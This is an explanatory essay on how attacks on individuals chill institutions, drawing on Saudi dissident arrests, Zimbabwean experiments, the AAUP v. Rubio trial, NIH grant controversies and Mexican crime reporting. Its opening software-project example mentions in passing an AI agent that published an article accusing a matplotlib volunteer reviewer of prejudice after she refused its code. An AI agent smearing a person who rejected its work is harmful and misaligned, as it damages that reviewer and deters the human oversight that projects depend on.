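# How attacks on individuals deter institutions: the channels, the evidence and the effect of scale

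## What does it take for an attack on one person to weaken an institution?

Courts, newspapers, election offices, scientific journals and software projects depend on people who make decisions under their own names. Someone who dislikes a decision can contest it through an appeal or a complaint, or can attack the person who made it through violence, threats, smears, lawsuits or the publication of private details such as a home address. Most of the harm falls on that person, but an attack can also make other people more cautious. Institutional deterrence occurs when enough of them grow cautious that the institution does less of its job or does it worse.

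The target of an attack is the person the attacker singles out. A bystander is someone in a similar position who learns of the attack without suffering one. Both usually hold an exposed post, a role that publicly ties its holder to decisions others may want to punish. Rules can change how exposed a post is. One American state required people collecting signatures for ballot initiatives to be registered voters and wear name badges. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1999, reasoning that it would leave fewer people to carry the message. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) lists the ruling with several others in which the Court protected anonymity because it expected people to keep quiet if they had to give their names.

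### From one attack to lost output

Take a volunteer who reviews contributions to a free software project. Strangers send in code, she reads it, and she accepts or refuses it under her own name. One day a contributor whose code she has refused publishes an article accusing her of prejudice, much as an AI agent did to a volunteer at the plotting library matplotlib in 2026. For the project as a whole to suffer through her colleagues, a chain of events has to run to its end:

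1. Someone attacks the reviewer.
2. Other reviewers learn of it.
3. They judge that it could happen to them.
4. They change their conduct: they review less, refuse less, or leave.
5. Nobody makes up the loss.
6. The project's output falls, because it takes in worse code or takes longer to release anything.

A break at any link stops the effect. If the attacker sends his threats privately and the reviewer never mentions them, her colleagues have nothing to react to. If they do hear of the attack, they may blame it on an old quarrel between the two and see no danger to themselves. They may see the danger and keep reviewing anyway. They may stop reviewing, but a colleague who works under a pseudonym may clear the queue. This is displacement, in which another person or place takes on the work that one has given up. Sometimes the queue goes unread and the software gets no worse, because the lost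 reviews were catching very little.

An attack affects the institution's output only if every step in the chain occurs, so the chance of that is the product of the chances of each step, given the ones before. This product can be small even when each step seems likely by itself. The chain is shorter in a project with a single competent reviewer. If she stops and nobody can replace her, the work stops too, whether or not the attack affects any bystanders.

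### Deterrence and backlash

An attack can affect its target and everyone else in opposite ways. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) studied what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known critics for what they had written online. The distinctions they draw also apply to attackers other than states. In direct deterrence, the target changes behaviour for fear of another attack. In indirect deterrence, bystanders change their behaviour for fear of being attacked themselves. In backlash, the attack makes targets or bystanders more willing to do what the attacker wanted to stop.

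Penney's *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes a clear case of direct deterrence by a private attacker. Using only a photograph and a login, someone impersonated the novelist Stephanie Feldman on Twitter and posted inflammatory statements in her name. As a result, she received months of threats and hate mail. She began to censor her own writing, withdrew from social media, and became too frightened to promote a book she had edited, partly because she feared for its contributors. Her experience alone doesn't show whether there was also indirect deterrence, in which other novelists and editors grew more careful after hearing of her case.

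Pan and Siegel also describe a downstream effect, in which people who repeat or imitate the target go on doing so after the target has changed. These people need not be afraid. In the software project, newcomers who learned to review by copying the volunteer would copy her new leniency too, perhaps without having heard of the article about her. An observer who saw standards slipping across the project might mistake this for fear. For reasons like this, Pan and Siegel measured the released prisoners, their followers and their prominent peers separately. A pooled figure would have hidden that the prisoners grew quieter while their followers grew more critical.

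### The bystander's decision

The idea that punishing some people silences others comes largely from American free speech law, where it is called the "chilling effect". According to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney 2022), the legal scholar Paul Freund first used the term in a 1951 article, and the Supreme Court later took up the idea. The classic case is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to Montgomery's police commissioner over an advertisement that contained minor factual errors. Justice Brennan objected that if such awards were allowed, critics of officials would hold back even true statements, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

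Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this worry into a theory, treating the subject as a branch of decision theory. A rational person who knows that her conduct is lawful still allows for the chance that a court will get it wrong. She weighs that risk against what she stands to gain, and sometimes she keeps quiet. Schauer also separated chill from ordinary deterrence, which is the purpose of most criminal law and is uncontroversial. Deterrence becomes a problem when fear stops people from doing things that they are entitled to do, or that others need them to do.

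Schauer had governments and courts in mind, but later writers and judges have extended the idea to private attackers. Youn (2013) distinguishes chill from government action from chill caused by private action. A factsheet from Global Freedom of Expression (2025) quotes a judgment against Turkey in which the European Court of Human Rights counted possible interference "by the authorities or by private parties".

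A simple rule captures the reasoning. A bystander holds back when

p × L > b

where p is the chance of attack as she perceives it, L is what she would lose if the attack came, and b is her personal benefit from doing the job properly. L includes the lawyer's bill and the lost months even if she is vindicated in the end. Strictly, p is the extra chance of attack that comes from doing the job properly. Where attackers pick their victims at random, caution buys no safety and there is no reason to hold back.

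An attack on someone else affects her decision only by changing one of these quantities. Suppose the news raises each person's estimate from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else. People whose b lies between p₀L and p₁L then stop. Those with a larger b carry on, and those with a smaller b had already stopped. The same attack can therefore stop everyone in one institution and no one in another, depending on how many people in each have a b in that range. An attack also has little effect on people who already knew how high the risk was. Pan and Siegel suggest this as one reason why other prominent Saudis did not stop speaking out. They already lived with the possibility of arbitrary arrest, and may have learned nothing new about their own risk from a peer's arrest.

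The rule also allows for backlash. Anger or loyalty to a colleague can make a bystander place more value on being seen to stand firm. In that case b rises along with p, and the bystander may either back down or stand firm.

Exposed posts are vulnerable because b is often small. The reviewer bears the whole of p × L herself, but when she rejects bad code, the benefit, B, goes to thousands of users, few of whom will ever know her name. Taking everyone together, it is worth her continuing as long as b + B is greater than p × L, but she continues only as long as b alone is greater. When p × L falls between b and b + B, stopping is sensible for her but leaves everyone else worse off.

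Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky make essentially this argument for giving chilled speech special protection in law. Speech benefits the audience and society as well as the speaker, so others lose too when she keeps quiet. They also describe advertising as the opposite case. One of the Supreme Court's main protections against chill is the overbreadth doctrine, which lets people challenge a law on behalf of others whom it might silence. The Court does not extend this doctrine to advertising, because the judges assume that the profit motive keeps advertisers talking. In the terms of the rule, they assume that an advertiser's b is large. That seems reasonable, though it is not a measurement.

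A salary raises b only if it depends on doing the job properly. An official who is paid the same for a timid decision as for a correct one has little private reason to take a risk for the correct one. In that case, b may consist mostly of professional pride and the respect of colleagues.

Penney thinks that this approach is too narrow and that research gives it little support. On his account, people under threat mostly conform, speaking and acting as they believe those around them expect. This may involve no weighing of penalties, and it changes what people say and do as well as silencing them. In the software project, a frightened reviewer might stop refusing bad code, as the rule predicts, or might start to praise whatever the loudest contributors favour. A researcher who counted only missing reviews would overlook the praise. The rule is still useful for working out what an attack has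 to change before bystanders will respond, but it describes their thinking poorly.

### The channels

Fear can affect the project's output in several ways. Other reviewers who have read the article about their colleague may avoid contentious submissions. They may also censor themselves, softening their comments to avoid being attacked. Some may resign, and people who would have been good replacements may not volunteer. This narrows the recruitment pipeline, the supply of people willing and able to take up exposed posts. Those who remain may pass awkward cases to somebody less exposed, such as a colleague who works under a pseudonym. The foundation that runs the project may accept the disputed code or stop taking contributions from strangers to avoid trouble. Displacement may offset these effects, since a rival project may pick up the abandoned work and users may lose nothing.

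These routes may need different amounts of pressure. A nervous board might give way after one article, while a generation of possible volunteers would presumably need to hear of many attacks before the work got a bad reputation. An attacker who wants that wider result needs an intimidation campaign, a series of attacks meant to change the behaviour of more people than are attacked. The resources a campaign takes depend a good deal on whether each attack requires personalised targeting, which means building it from facts about one particular person.

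### What counts as evidence

Deterrence is hard to document because it consists of things that did not happen. American judges have mostly relied on intuition. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused to let reporters shield their sources from grand juries, calling the claim that sources would otherwise stop talking largely speculative. In 2011 the Court struck down an Arizona campaign finance law for discouraging political spending, without proof that the law had done so, and remarked that "it is never easy to prove a negative". Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky conclude that rulings like these differ only in the judges' guesses about how people outside the case would behave.

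Better evidence needs a comparison with people or places that the attack did not touch, because the number of reviews in the software project might have fallen that month anyway. It also needs to record behaviour, since people may not act as afraid or as unmoved as they say they are. Finally, it needs to measure what the institution produces, to show whether the lost work mattered or whether someone else did it.

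*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) is a careful and informative study, though it does not meet all of them. In 2003 a US congressman tried to cancel five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. A few months later a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list, compiled by a conservative lobbying group, of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers in 2005 and 2006, then surveyed all the researchers involved and received 82 replies. About half said that they now kept provocative words out of their applications; one who studied sex workers now called them "women at risk". Another 17 per cent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and four people had changed jobs,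 left the country or given up academic research. One researcher had added abstinence to a study despite believing that it did not work, which is the kind of conformity Penney describes.

These reports describe particular actions, so they are stronger evidence than expressions of worry. Worry and action did not always match, since researchers who called their place on the list a badge of honour also censored themselves. But the researchers were reporting their own actions two or three years after the event, and only half of the group answered. Those most affected may have been the most willing to answer. Kempner had no comparison group, and researchers who were not on the list may have been deleting the same words in those years, especially as NIH staff often advised applicants to do so. The loss to science is also uncertain, because it depends on whether studies were abandoned or only given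 duller titles, which need not change their findings.

All 82 were also targets, so the survey is evidence about direct deterrence but not about the effect on bystanders. A study of bystanders in the same affair would have to compare applications from before and after 2003 by sex researchers who were not on the list with those from a field that no one in Congress had mocked. It would also have to count the findings that each group went on to publish.

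## Do bystanders hold back when a prominent person is attacked?

Kempner surveyed only the targets of attacks. Pan and Siegel also followed bystanders in Saudi Arabia and found no sign that imprisoning prominent critics silenced anyone else. An experiment with opposition supporters in Zimbabwe and a trial over the arrests of foreign students in the United States both suggest that bystanders do hold back. These results are compatible, because the bystanders in each place had different reasons to think they were in danger.

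### The Saudi arrests

Pan and Siegel searched news and human rights reports for well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned in connection with their online activity. They found 49, including Sunni and Shia clerics, women's rights activists and anti-corruption campaigners. Thirty-six still had active Twitter accounts in January 2017, and the government had released 25 by then.

The study drew on over 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017 and compared three groups before and after the arrests: the prisoners, their "engaged followers" (people who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to them), and 14 prominent Saudis who stayed free. Pan and Siegel found the 14 by looking for large accounts whose tweets most resembled a prisoner's. They also used Google searches for the prisoners' names to measure what the public looked up in private. Native Arabic speakers rated samples of tweets as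 critical, neutral or supportive, which gave each group an average score between −1 and 1. To check whether a change in the number of tweets could be due to chance, Pan and Siegel repeated the comparison 10,000 times with random dates in place of the real ones.

The prisoners tweeted less after their release, both in the first month and over the first year. Only about 3 per cent of the random dates produced a fall as large as the one in the first month. The prisoners' average score on the regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release. One liberal activist who had defended the Arab Spring uprisings now used a television interview to praise Prince Mohammed bin Salman's performance. Calls for protest, previously about 1.5 per cent of their tweets, almost disappeared. The deterrence weakened but lasted over the following year, when the average score turned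 negative again but stayed milder than before their arrest.

The number of tweets in which followers engaged with the prisoners did not detectably fall, even when Pan and Siegel counted only people who had engaged before the arrest. The prisoners' tweets drew an average of 13 retweets each in the year before arrest and 60 in the year after release. Part of that rise may have come from the prisoners tweeting less, which would have concentrated the same attention on fewer tweets. The followers' own tweets also became more critical of the regime, its policies and Saudi society, but Pan and Siegel describe these changes as "not consistently statistically significant". The evidence that followers were not deterred is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became more critical.

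The sample behind the finding of greater criticism also leaves out followers who were frightened by the arrest and never mentioned the prisoner again. Pan and Siegel included only followers who had engaged with a prisoner both before and after the arrest, so that they would not mistake bold newcomers for old followers who had grown bolder.

Public engagement held up, and Google searches jumped at the time of the arrests before falling back to their earlier level. This helps to rule out hidden fear, because frightened people who were still interested would have kept searching in private but stopped tweeting.

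The 14 peers, who had the most reason to fear arrest, neither tweeted less nor softened what they wrote. This is the most surprising result and the least certain. The group is small, and Pan and Siegel rated its tweets for only a month after the arrests. They chose the peers by their tweets from 2013 and 2014, so anyone whom an earlier arrest had already silenced could not have qualified. Some peers may also have been out of the authorities' reach. By the time the study appeared, Hala al-Dosari, whom Pan and Siegel matched with three imprisoned women's rights activists, had a post at Harvard, and the human rights activist Waleed al-Sulais had gone into exile.

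The arrests probably provoked some of the criticism, rather than deterring everyone while it rose for other reasons. In slides presenting the study, Pan and Siegel note that critical tweets mentioned the arrests, as did the terms that people searched for alongside the prisoners' names. For some prisoners there was also a long gap between the offending tweets and the arrest, so the later criticism was probably not just a continuation of the original controversy. The study can't show whether criticism would have risen much further without the arrests, because it has no group of Saudis who never heard of them.

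### When to expect backlash

Pan and Siegel expect punishing critics to cause a backlash under four conditions: the punishment is public and falls on prominent people, formal protest organisations are largely absent, the government cannot remove posts quickly and selectively, and seeing the arrest does not change what observers believe about their own risk. The last condition matters most. Saudi Arabia met the first three. It could not reliably remove posts because Twitter did not always comply with its requests.

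Two groups of Saudis could meet that fourth condition for opposite reasons. Prominent critics already knew that their risk was high. Ordinary followers each faced little risk, because about 8.5 million accounts had engaged with the prisoners. Even if all 49 prisoners had come from among those accounts, that would be about one in 170,000 over seven years. The true risk was higher, since the 49 included only well-known people, but the arrest of a famous cleric was still weak evidence that the police would come for someone who had retweeted him.

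The result should change when governments punish people whom ordinary users see as like themselves. Pan and Siegel give the example of China in 2013, where a crackdown on online dissent reached a middle-school student. In late 2017, after the period their data cover, Saudi Arabia detained about 500 business people, princes, ministers and activists. It has since targeted opponents abroad, including the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Someone who felt safe retweeting a cleric in 2013 might not have felt safe doing so in 2018.

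Organisation also matters. Pan and Siegel contrast their findings with those of Sullivan and Davenport (2017), who studied a movement whose members suffered repression after a protest. Members who had stayed away from the protest escaped punishment but later left the movement. They may have left because those who attended looked down on them, in which case the repression reduced the movement's membership without frightening the people who left.

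### What fear does by itself

Saudi observers may have seen the arrests without becoming more afraid. In *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), Lauren Young tested whether fear itself affects dissent. She recruited 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe and randomly assigned them to either an exercise that made them mildly fearful or a neutral one. The fearful group was less willing to dissent, both in answers to hypothetical questions and in a measure of actual behaviour. In a talk before publication, *Psychology of Political Risk in Autocracy* (2016), she put the fall in the behavioural measure at 14 to 23 per cent. Fear also made people more pessimistic and more averse to risk.

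Because the exercises were assigned at random, the two groups faced the same real danger on average, so the difference between them must come from the exercises. Under the rule that a bystander holds back when p × L is greater than b, pessimism raises p, the perceived chance of attack, and risk aversion gives more weight to L, the loss. Both can happen even if the person has learned nothing new about the attacker. An attack that frightens people can therefore deter them more than the information it conveys would justify.

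The experiment cannot show how much fear an attack on a stranger produces, or how long it lasts. Real repression may also arouse anger. LeBas's *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty* reports repeated surveys of the same Zimbabweans in the months around the 2018 election, when the government cracked down on protest. It compares changes among people exposed to repression with changes among people who were not. Exposure to repression increased people's intention to dissent, and so did seeing others dissent.

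These results come from the same country but measure different things, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The experiment isolated the effect of fear, while the election surveys captured people's whole reaction to seeing a crackdown, at a time when protest might have affected who governed. The surveys are closer to real life, but they recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did, and exposure to repression was not randomly assigned. People who saw repression may have differed from those who did not in ways that also affected how they reacted to the election.

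### Arrests on American campuses

In March 2025 the US government began arresting non-citizen students and academics who had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism or criticised Israel. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued, arguing that the arrests had frightened their other non-citizen members out of speaking. The case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to a nine-day trial that July. None of the five people whose arrests were central to the case testified (The Harvard Crimson, 2025). The plaintiffs relied on testimony from other non-citizens, so the evidence is about the arrests' effect on bystanders.

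Several of them traced their fear to the arrest of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University. Plain-clothes agents seized her on a street near Boston on 25 March, and a security camera filmed it. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, Judge William Young (2025) found no evidence that she had done more than co-write an article critical of Israel and of her university's investments, and belong to a student group that took the same position. Four days before the arrest, the State Department had noted in a memo that investigators had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism.

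Professor Hyska, an AAUP member, testified that the video frightened her partly because she could identify with Öztürk. She had just drafted an article criticising the Trump administration. She had published such criticism before, but this time she decided it was not safe and withheld the article. Professor Nickel, an immigrant, called the arrest his turning point. He resolved to avoid protests, write nothing and sign no public letters, and he cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother. Professor Al-Ali also described the video as very frightening.

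The two associations also described their own losses. Veena Dubal, the AAUP's general counsel, testified that previously active non-citizen members had stopped coming to meetings or attended with their cameras off. She spent time on lists of immigration lawyers and on meetings about whether it was safe to travel. MESA submitted evidence that it had received fewer proposals for its annual conference and had probably lost members.

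Government witnesses denied that there was any policy of deporting people for their opinions, and the government's lawyer suggested that the fear was self-imposed, quoting Kierkegaard's line that "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom". Judge Young agreed that there was no policy of deporting every pro-Palestinian non-citizen, but he found that the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security had meant to deport a few people publicly to frighten others like them into silence, and that they had succeeded. Two days after Öztürk's arrest, the Secretary of State said that he might already have revoked more than 300 visas and was doing it every day. The next day he said that the overwhelming majority of foreign students would keep theirs, because they were not involved in such movements. A student deciding whether to join a protest could see from these remarks that staying quiet was safer.

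Bystanders have so far won in court but cannot count on the courts to protect them. In January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered courts to presume retaliation if the government changed the immigration status of eligible members of the two associations. At a hearing that month he spoke of attempts to "pick off certain people" (Associated Press, *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status*, 2026). The case is now on appeal, and the appeals court has suspended the presumption of retaliation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs (*American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*). In August 2026 the plaintiffs asked that court to stop the government from continuing to enforce the policy (Eakin, *1st Circ. Asked To Stop Student Removals For Palestine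 Speech*, 2026). Later that month a second federal court ruled for the plaintiffs in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a similar challenge over students on F-1 visas. *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) quotes Judge Noël Wise as saying that freedom of speech "belongs to the people".

Testimony like this is good evidence that indirect deterrence affected particular people. Hyska described a decision about a particular article and gave its date, and the draft was an exhibit at the trial. The witnesses spoke under oath, and the government's lawyer could question them. They also explained their reasons, which can't be learned from counts of tweets.

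Testimony can't show how common the reaction was, because the plaintiffs needed examples of people who had gone quiet and had no reason to call members who had carried on as before. The judge also refused to let witnesses testify anonymously, so the most frightened academics may have declined to appear, even though he forbade anyone to retaliate against witnesses. Those who did appear avoided protests and newspapers but were willing to criticise the government in open court.

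The cause is also hard to isolate. Judge Young attributed part of the officials' success to the administration's wider attack on free speech, which academics who heard about the arrests were also experiencing. MESA might have received fewer proposals for several reasons, including worries about crossing the border. A court deciding whether officials unlawfully chilled speech does not need to estimate how many people would have spoken otherwise.

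A court also has to decide whom to believe when people say they acted out of fear. Agents involved in the arrests said that they wore masks partly because they feared exposure and harassment. If true, that would be a small case of deterrence. Judge Young accepted the academics' accounts of their own fear but rejected the agents' explanation as disingenuous. He may have been right about both, but people can give fear as a reason when they have another one.

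### Why the results differ

The three bodies of evidence are consistent with one another if we apply the rule to each group of bystanders. For most Saudi followers, p was tiny both before and after the arrests. For the prominent Saudis, p was already high, and those who had kept criticising the monarchy despite this presumably had a large b. The arrests therefore gave neither group much reason to change its behaviour.

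The American academics initially faced a very different risk. Judge Young noted that officials had used the relevant deportation power only a handful of times before 2025, and found no evidence that they had ever used it against speech inside the country. A foreign professor could reasonably have put the probability of punishment, p, near zero. That was no longer reasonable after officials arrested Öztürk, who had done little more than co-write an article in a student newspaper. The potential loss, L, was also very large, since it included the professor's job, her home and perhaps weeks in detention (Öztürk spent six weeks there). The private benefit of publishing one more opinion piece, b, was small by comparison, so even a slight rise in p could be enough to deter the professor from publishing.

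Lauren Young's experiment suggests that the video added to this. People who watched agents seize a frightened student may have felt more at risk than the number of arrests warranted. LeBas's surveys suggest that the same kind of event can have the opposite effect elsewhere because people value taking part more when they are angry, or when they see others protesting and think the outcome is still undecided. The American witnesses were deciding alone whether to publish or travel, and could expect no such benefit.

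This explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it directly. Pan and Siegel did not ask Saudis how likely they thought their own arrest was. They suggest that people's estimates stayed the same on the grounds that their behaviour did. If researchers always infer perceived risk from behaviour, no result could disprove the explanation, because they would take silence as evidence that people saw more danger and defiance as evidence that they did not. In a proper test, researchers would ask bystanders to estimate their own risk before and after an attack, then track what they did.

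### When the attacker can only smear

In all of these cases the attacker was a state that could imprison people. A contributor with a grudge against a software reviewer usually threatens a smaller loss, such as a damaged reputation, many abusive messages or perhaps a legal bill. Private attackers can threaten worse, as the murders of Italian politicians and Mexican journalists show. The target of a smear may also have an employer and colleagues to help her, whereas Pan and Siegel think direct deterrence was strong in Saudi Arabia partly because the prisoners had no organisation to protect them. A smear should therefore silence fewer targets than prison does.

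Other bystanders may be less steady than the Saudi peers, who were dissidents and had shown by their conduct that speaking out was worth a great deal to them. Most people in exposed posts have not chosen to be dissidents. As an invented example, suppose that prison would be as bad for a dissident as losing 20,000 hours, and that speaking out is worth 5,000 hours to her. She holds back only if speaking out adds more than 25 percentage points to her chance of prison. For the reviewer, a smear might be as bad as losing 200 hours, but refusing one bad piece of code may be worth only one hour. She gives way once refusing adds more than half a percentage point to her chance of a smear. The smear is the more effective deterrent here, though it is the weaker attack, because the reviewer gains so little by refusing.

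A smear may also produce less backlash than imprisonment. The Saudi followers knew who had imprisoned their favourite cleric, and had no reason to think worse of him. Colleagues who read an accusation against the reviewer may half believe it and keep their distance. If the accuser is anonymous, those who don't believe it don't know who to be angry with. Pan and Siegel expect less backlash when a government punishes its critics covertly, and an anonymous smear is similar in that it hides the attacker, although the accusation itself is public.

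Bystanders' reactions also depend on what they infer about their own risk of being attacked. An accusation that the attacker could make against anyone who refused his code raises the perceived risk for all the reviewer's colleagues, while one about something specific to her past doesn't change it. He can repeat the accusation without a police force or legal authority, as long as he has time to write it and people are willing to read it.

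Some of those readers may have powers that he lacks. In February 2025, Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel, published a posting about Öztürk. On 17 March the investigators attached it to their report on her, and agents arrested her eight days later. The file also contained her article, so she might have been arrested without the posting. But a non-citizen academic who found her name on such a site that spring had to count detention among the possible consequences.

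## How much self-censorship follows, and how can it be measured?

Professor Hyska had already drafted the article she withheld, so she could show it to a court. Self-censorship usually leaves no such evidence, because the scientist never writes the proposal or the reporter never makes the phone call.

Researchers can ask people what they have held back, but the results depend on who is willing to reply and how well respondents know their own motives. Kempner's survey of American scientists is a good example of this approach. Researchers can also compare what people published with an independent record of what there was to publish, and the best examples come from Mexican newspapers. Few fields have such a record, and even a clear gap in the published work doesn't show why it exists.

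### What the scientists reported

Eighty-two researchers answered Kempner's survey, about half of the 162 whom critics had publicly named. About half of the respondents now kept words such as "gay", "bathhouses" and "needle-exchange" out of their NIH applications. Twenty-four per cent changed more than wording, with 17 per cent dropping studies or not renewing them and another 7 per cent reframing studies to make them less sensitive. Four respondents changed careers. Two of them had been raising their own salaries from grants and moved to research jobs with guaranteed pay.

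About half the group didn't answer, which leaves a lot of room for error. The 24 per cent of respondents who changed their research were about 20 people. If none of the 80 non-respondents changed theirs, the true share would be 12 per cent. If all of them did, it would be 62 per cent. Kempner found signs of bias in both directions. Three people refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic about the study. The true share is probably well inside the range, but the survey can't narrow it further.

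Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it. This rule excludes people who changed subjects for ordinary reasons, but it depends on researchers being right about why they made changes. Respondents had won some grants and lost others in the two or three years before the survey, and someone whose application had failed might well have blamed the politicians. A few respondents checked their memories against saved correspondence. Kempner accepts that the study can't show that the controversy caused the changes.

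The answers also show that some obvious measures of self-censorship would have worked badly. About 10 per cent said the attack had made them more committed to their research, and a survey of attitudes would have recorded that but missed their self-censorship. A count of applications would have missed it too, because all but eight of the 82 respondents had already applied to the NIH again. Although 71 per cent agreed the controversy had produced a chilling effect, only 34 per cent thought it had reduced their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner's explanation is that respondents expected their precautions to protect them.

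Kempner points out that searching the NIH's public database for grants on sexual behaviour before and after 2003 would not be a reliable check, because researchers had removed the words that anyone would search for. Someone using the database could not tell a study that had only changed its title from one that no longer existed.

Most of the researchers considered the new wording cosmetic, but others thought it did some damage because colleagues could no longer find the newest work in the database. Some changes went beyond wording, and one researcher said that those NIH officers recommended could amount to "doing a different project". The clearest losses came when researchers changed subject. One sexuality researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in monogamous heterosexual marriages. The number of sexuality studies stayed the same,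 but the original question would go unanswered unless another researcher took it up.

All these figures describe targets. Kempner says that the effect on graduate students, junior researchers and others who escaped the list remains unknown.

### What newspapers stopped printing

Crime reporting, unlike sex research, can be checked against an independent record, because coroners register homicides whether or not newspapers report them. In *Don't Read All About It*, a working paper, Lucas, Marshall and Riaz (2020) used Mexican coroners' records to measure how reporting changed when drug cartels moved into a municipality. For each year from 2000 to 2010, they compared the number of homicides with the number of reported incidents of violence between cartels. Across the country, every hundred additional homicides went with about 25 additional reports. They then compared changes in municipalities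 that a cartel entered with changes over the same years in municipalities that no cartel had entered. The presence of a cartel lowered the figure by almost 10 reports per hundred homicides, or about 40 per cent.

The comparison assumes that reporting in the two sets of places would otherwise have followed similar trends. In support, Lucas and colleagues found that reporting was not already declining in the places cartels later entered.

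The 40 per cent fall is in the number of reports that each extra homicide produced, not in total coverage. On the same estimates, the arrival of a cartel also added about two reports a year regardless of the number of homicides, presumably because cartels brought the kind of violence that the reports described. Total reports would therefore have fallen only in places with more than about 23 homicides a year, and the average was five. Some of the silence may have been official, because 36 of the 105 sources of reports were government agencies. Lucas and colleagues also located the cartels from news stories that mentioned them, so a town whose press a cartel had silenced completely could have counted as free of cartels. That would make the estimated effect too small.

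A case study they cite avoids some of these problems by comparing two newspapers' accounts of the same events. *El Bravo*, in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas, printed fewer facts than *The Brownsville Herald*, just across the border in Texas.

None of this shows that the journalists were censoring themselves. Self-censorship means leaving out a story in case a cartel makes a threat, but the journalists may have been obeying threats already made. They may also have been obeying their employer's censorship policy, which *Examining the Practices That Mexican Journalists Employ to Reduce Risk* (2017) treats as a separate practice from self-censorship. Lucas and colleagues can't say how much of the missing coverage is due to each of these causes.

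In 2018 interviewers telephoned the heads of news at local newspapers and radio stations across Mexico to find out how often cartels gave them instructions, and 73 per cent of eligible outlets took part. The interviewers first asked how often people connected to local organised crime asked the outlet to change or drop a story. Thirty-four per cent of newspapers reported at least one such request a year.

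An editor might be too frightened to admit this, so the interviewers also used a list experiment. They read out a list of events and asked only how many the outlet had experienced in the past year. One randomly chosen group heard three events: covering Mexico's World Cup team, reporting a violent event in the municipality and winning a journalism award. Another group heard the same three plus a request from organised crime to change or drop a story. Nobody had to reveal which events had happened, but the second group's average should exceed the first's by the share of outlets that had received a request. The difference for newspapers was 0.27, which implies that 27 per cent had received one, though the margin of error is wide, from about 6 to 48 per cent. The direct question had produced a slightly higher figure, so there is no sign that editors were concealing much.

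Local governments made such requests more often than cartels did, and reached 46 per cent of newspapers according to the list experiment. Yet 81 per cent of outlets said they reported very carefully to avoid antagonising criminals, compared with 60 per cent for government officials. A cartel can kill a reporter, while a town hall more often withdraws its advertising, so the difference fits the rule that people weigh the size of a loss as well as its probability. The extra care is probably self-censorship in the strict sense, but nobody has measured what it removed from the news.

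### Names and bylines

A newspaper can also keep covering murders but stop naming the killers. Dorff, Henry and Ley (2023) tested for this in *Does Violence Against Journalists Deter Detailed Reporting?*, using 8,174 crime stories from 2006 to 2016 in *Reforma*, one of Mexico's leading national newspapers. They counted how often the paper named particular armed groups each month. *Reforma* named fewer groups when attacks on journalists increased and more when the homicide rate increased.

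In *How Violence Against Journalists Affects the News*, Dorff, Henry and Ley attribute the contrast to two pressures. Readers want to know more as violence spreads, but reporters become vaguer when the violence targets journalists. General danger is also less likely to explain the vaguer reporting, since it had the opposite effect.

The study comes closer than Kempner's to measuring indirect deterrence. Dorff and colleagues counted attacks on journalists throughout Mexico, most of whom did not work for *Reforma*, and accounted separately for attacks on the paper's own staff. They also chose a newspaper they expected to resist pressure. *Reforma* did not depend on government money and had refused to sign a 2011 agreement among Mexican media to restrict crime coverage. If its reporters grew more cautious, those at poorer local papers may have become even more so.

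Fear is only one possible reason for the missing names. As the number of criminal groups grew, it may have become harder to know which of them was responsible for a killing. *Reforma* had also begun to print short bulletins that listed the dead without details, partly because it lacked the staff to cover so many violent events, according to a former member of its editorial team. Dorff and colleagues accounted for both changes and still found the effect. But their measure was a monthly total of names, so it would presumably also fall if *Reforma* printed fewer crime stories.

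*Reforma* could print some dangerous details without exposing the reporter by leaving off the byline. A former editor told Dorff and colleagues that the paper preferred running a story without the reporter's name to not running it at all. In months with more anonymous bylines, the paper also named armed groups more often, and the link between attacks and vagueness weakened once the analysis included bylines. The interviews make it believable that anonymity helped get these names into print, but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Both quantities are monthly totals, so a month with many crime stories would tend to have more of each even if anonymity had no effect.

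An anonymous byline protects a reporter only if someone else could have written the story. One correspondent was *Reforma*'s only reporter in his state, so local people knew who had supplied anything the paper published from there. Armed civilians had threatened him twice, and he had seen a dozen local reporters murdered. He kept covering violence but became more careful about what he wrote.

Leaving out a word can do more harm in a newspaper than in a grant application. A scientist can delete "sex workers" from a title and still carry out the same study. But if a crime story leaves out the name of the criminal group, readers cannot tell who controls their town and will find it harder to ask which politicians are protecting the killers.

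### Criticism of officials and the role of allies

Officials attack Mexican journalists too. Salazar (2019), in *Strategic Allies and the Survival of Critical Media under Repressive Conditions*, examined 1,217 front-page headlines from 62 local newspapers between 2011 and 2013. To avoid picking unusual weeks, she assembled two weeks of randomly chosen days for each newspaper in each year. She compared the share of headlines that criticised the state government with the number of attacks on journalists by officials in that state.

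Only 14 per cent of the headlines were critical. Each additional attack was associated with 3.9 to 7.7 per cent fewer critical headlines, depending on the statistical model, so a state where 14 per cent of headlines were critical would drop to about 13 per cent after one attack. Deaths linked to organised crime were associated with slightly more criticism, which matches the pattern at *Reforma*.

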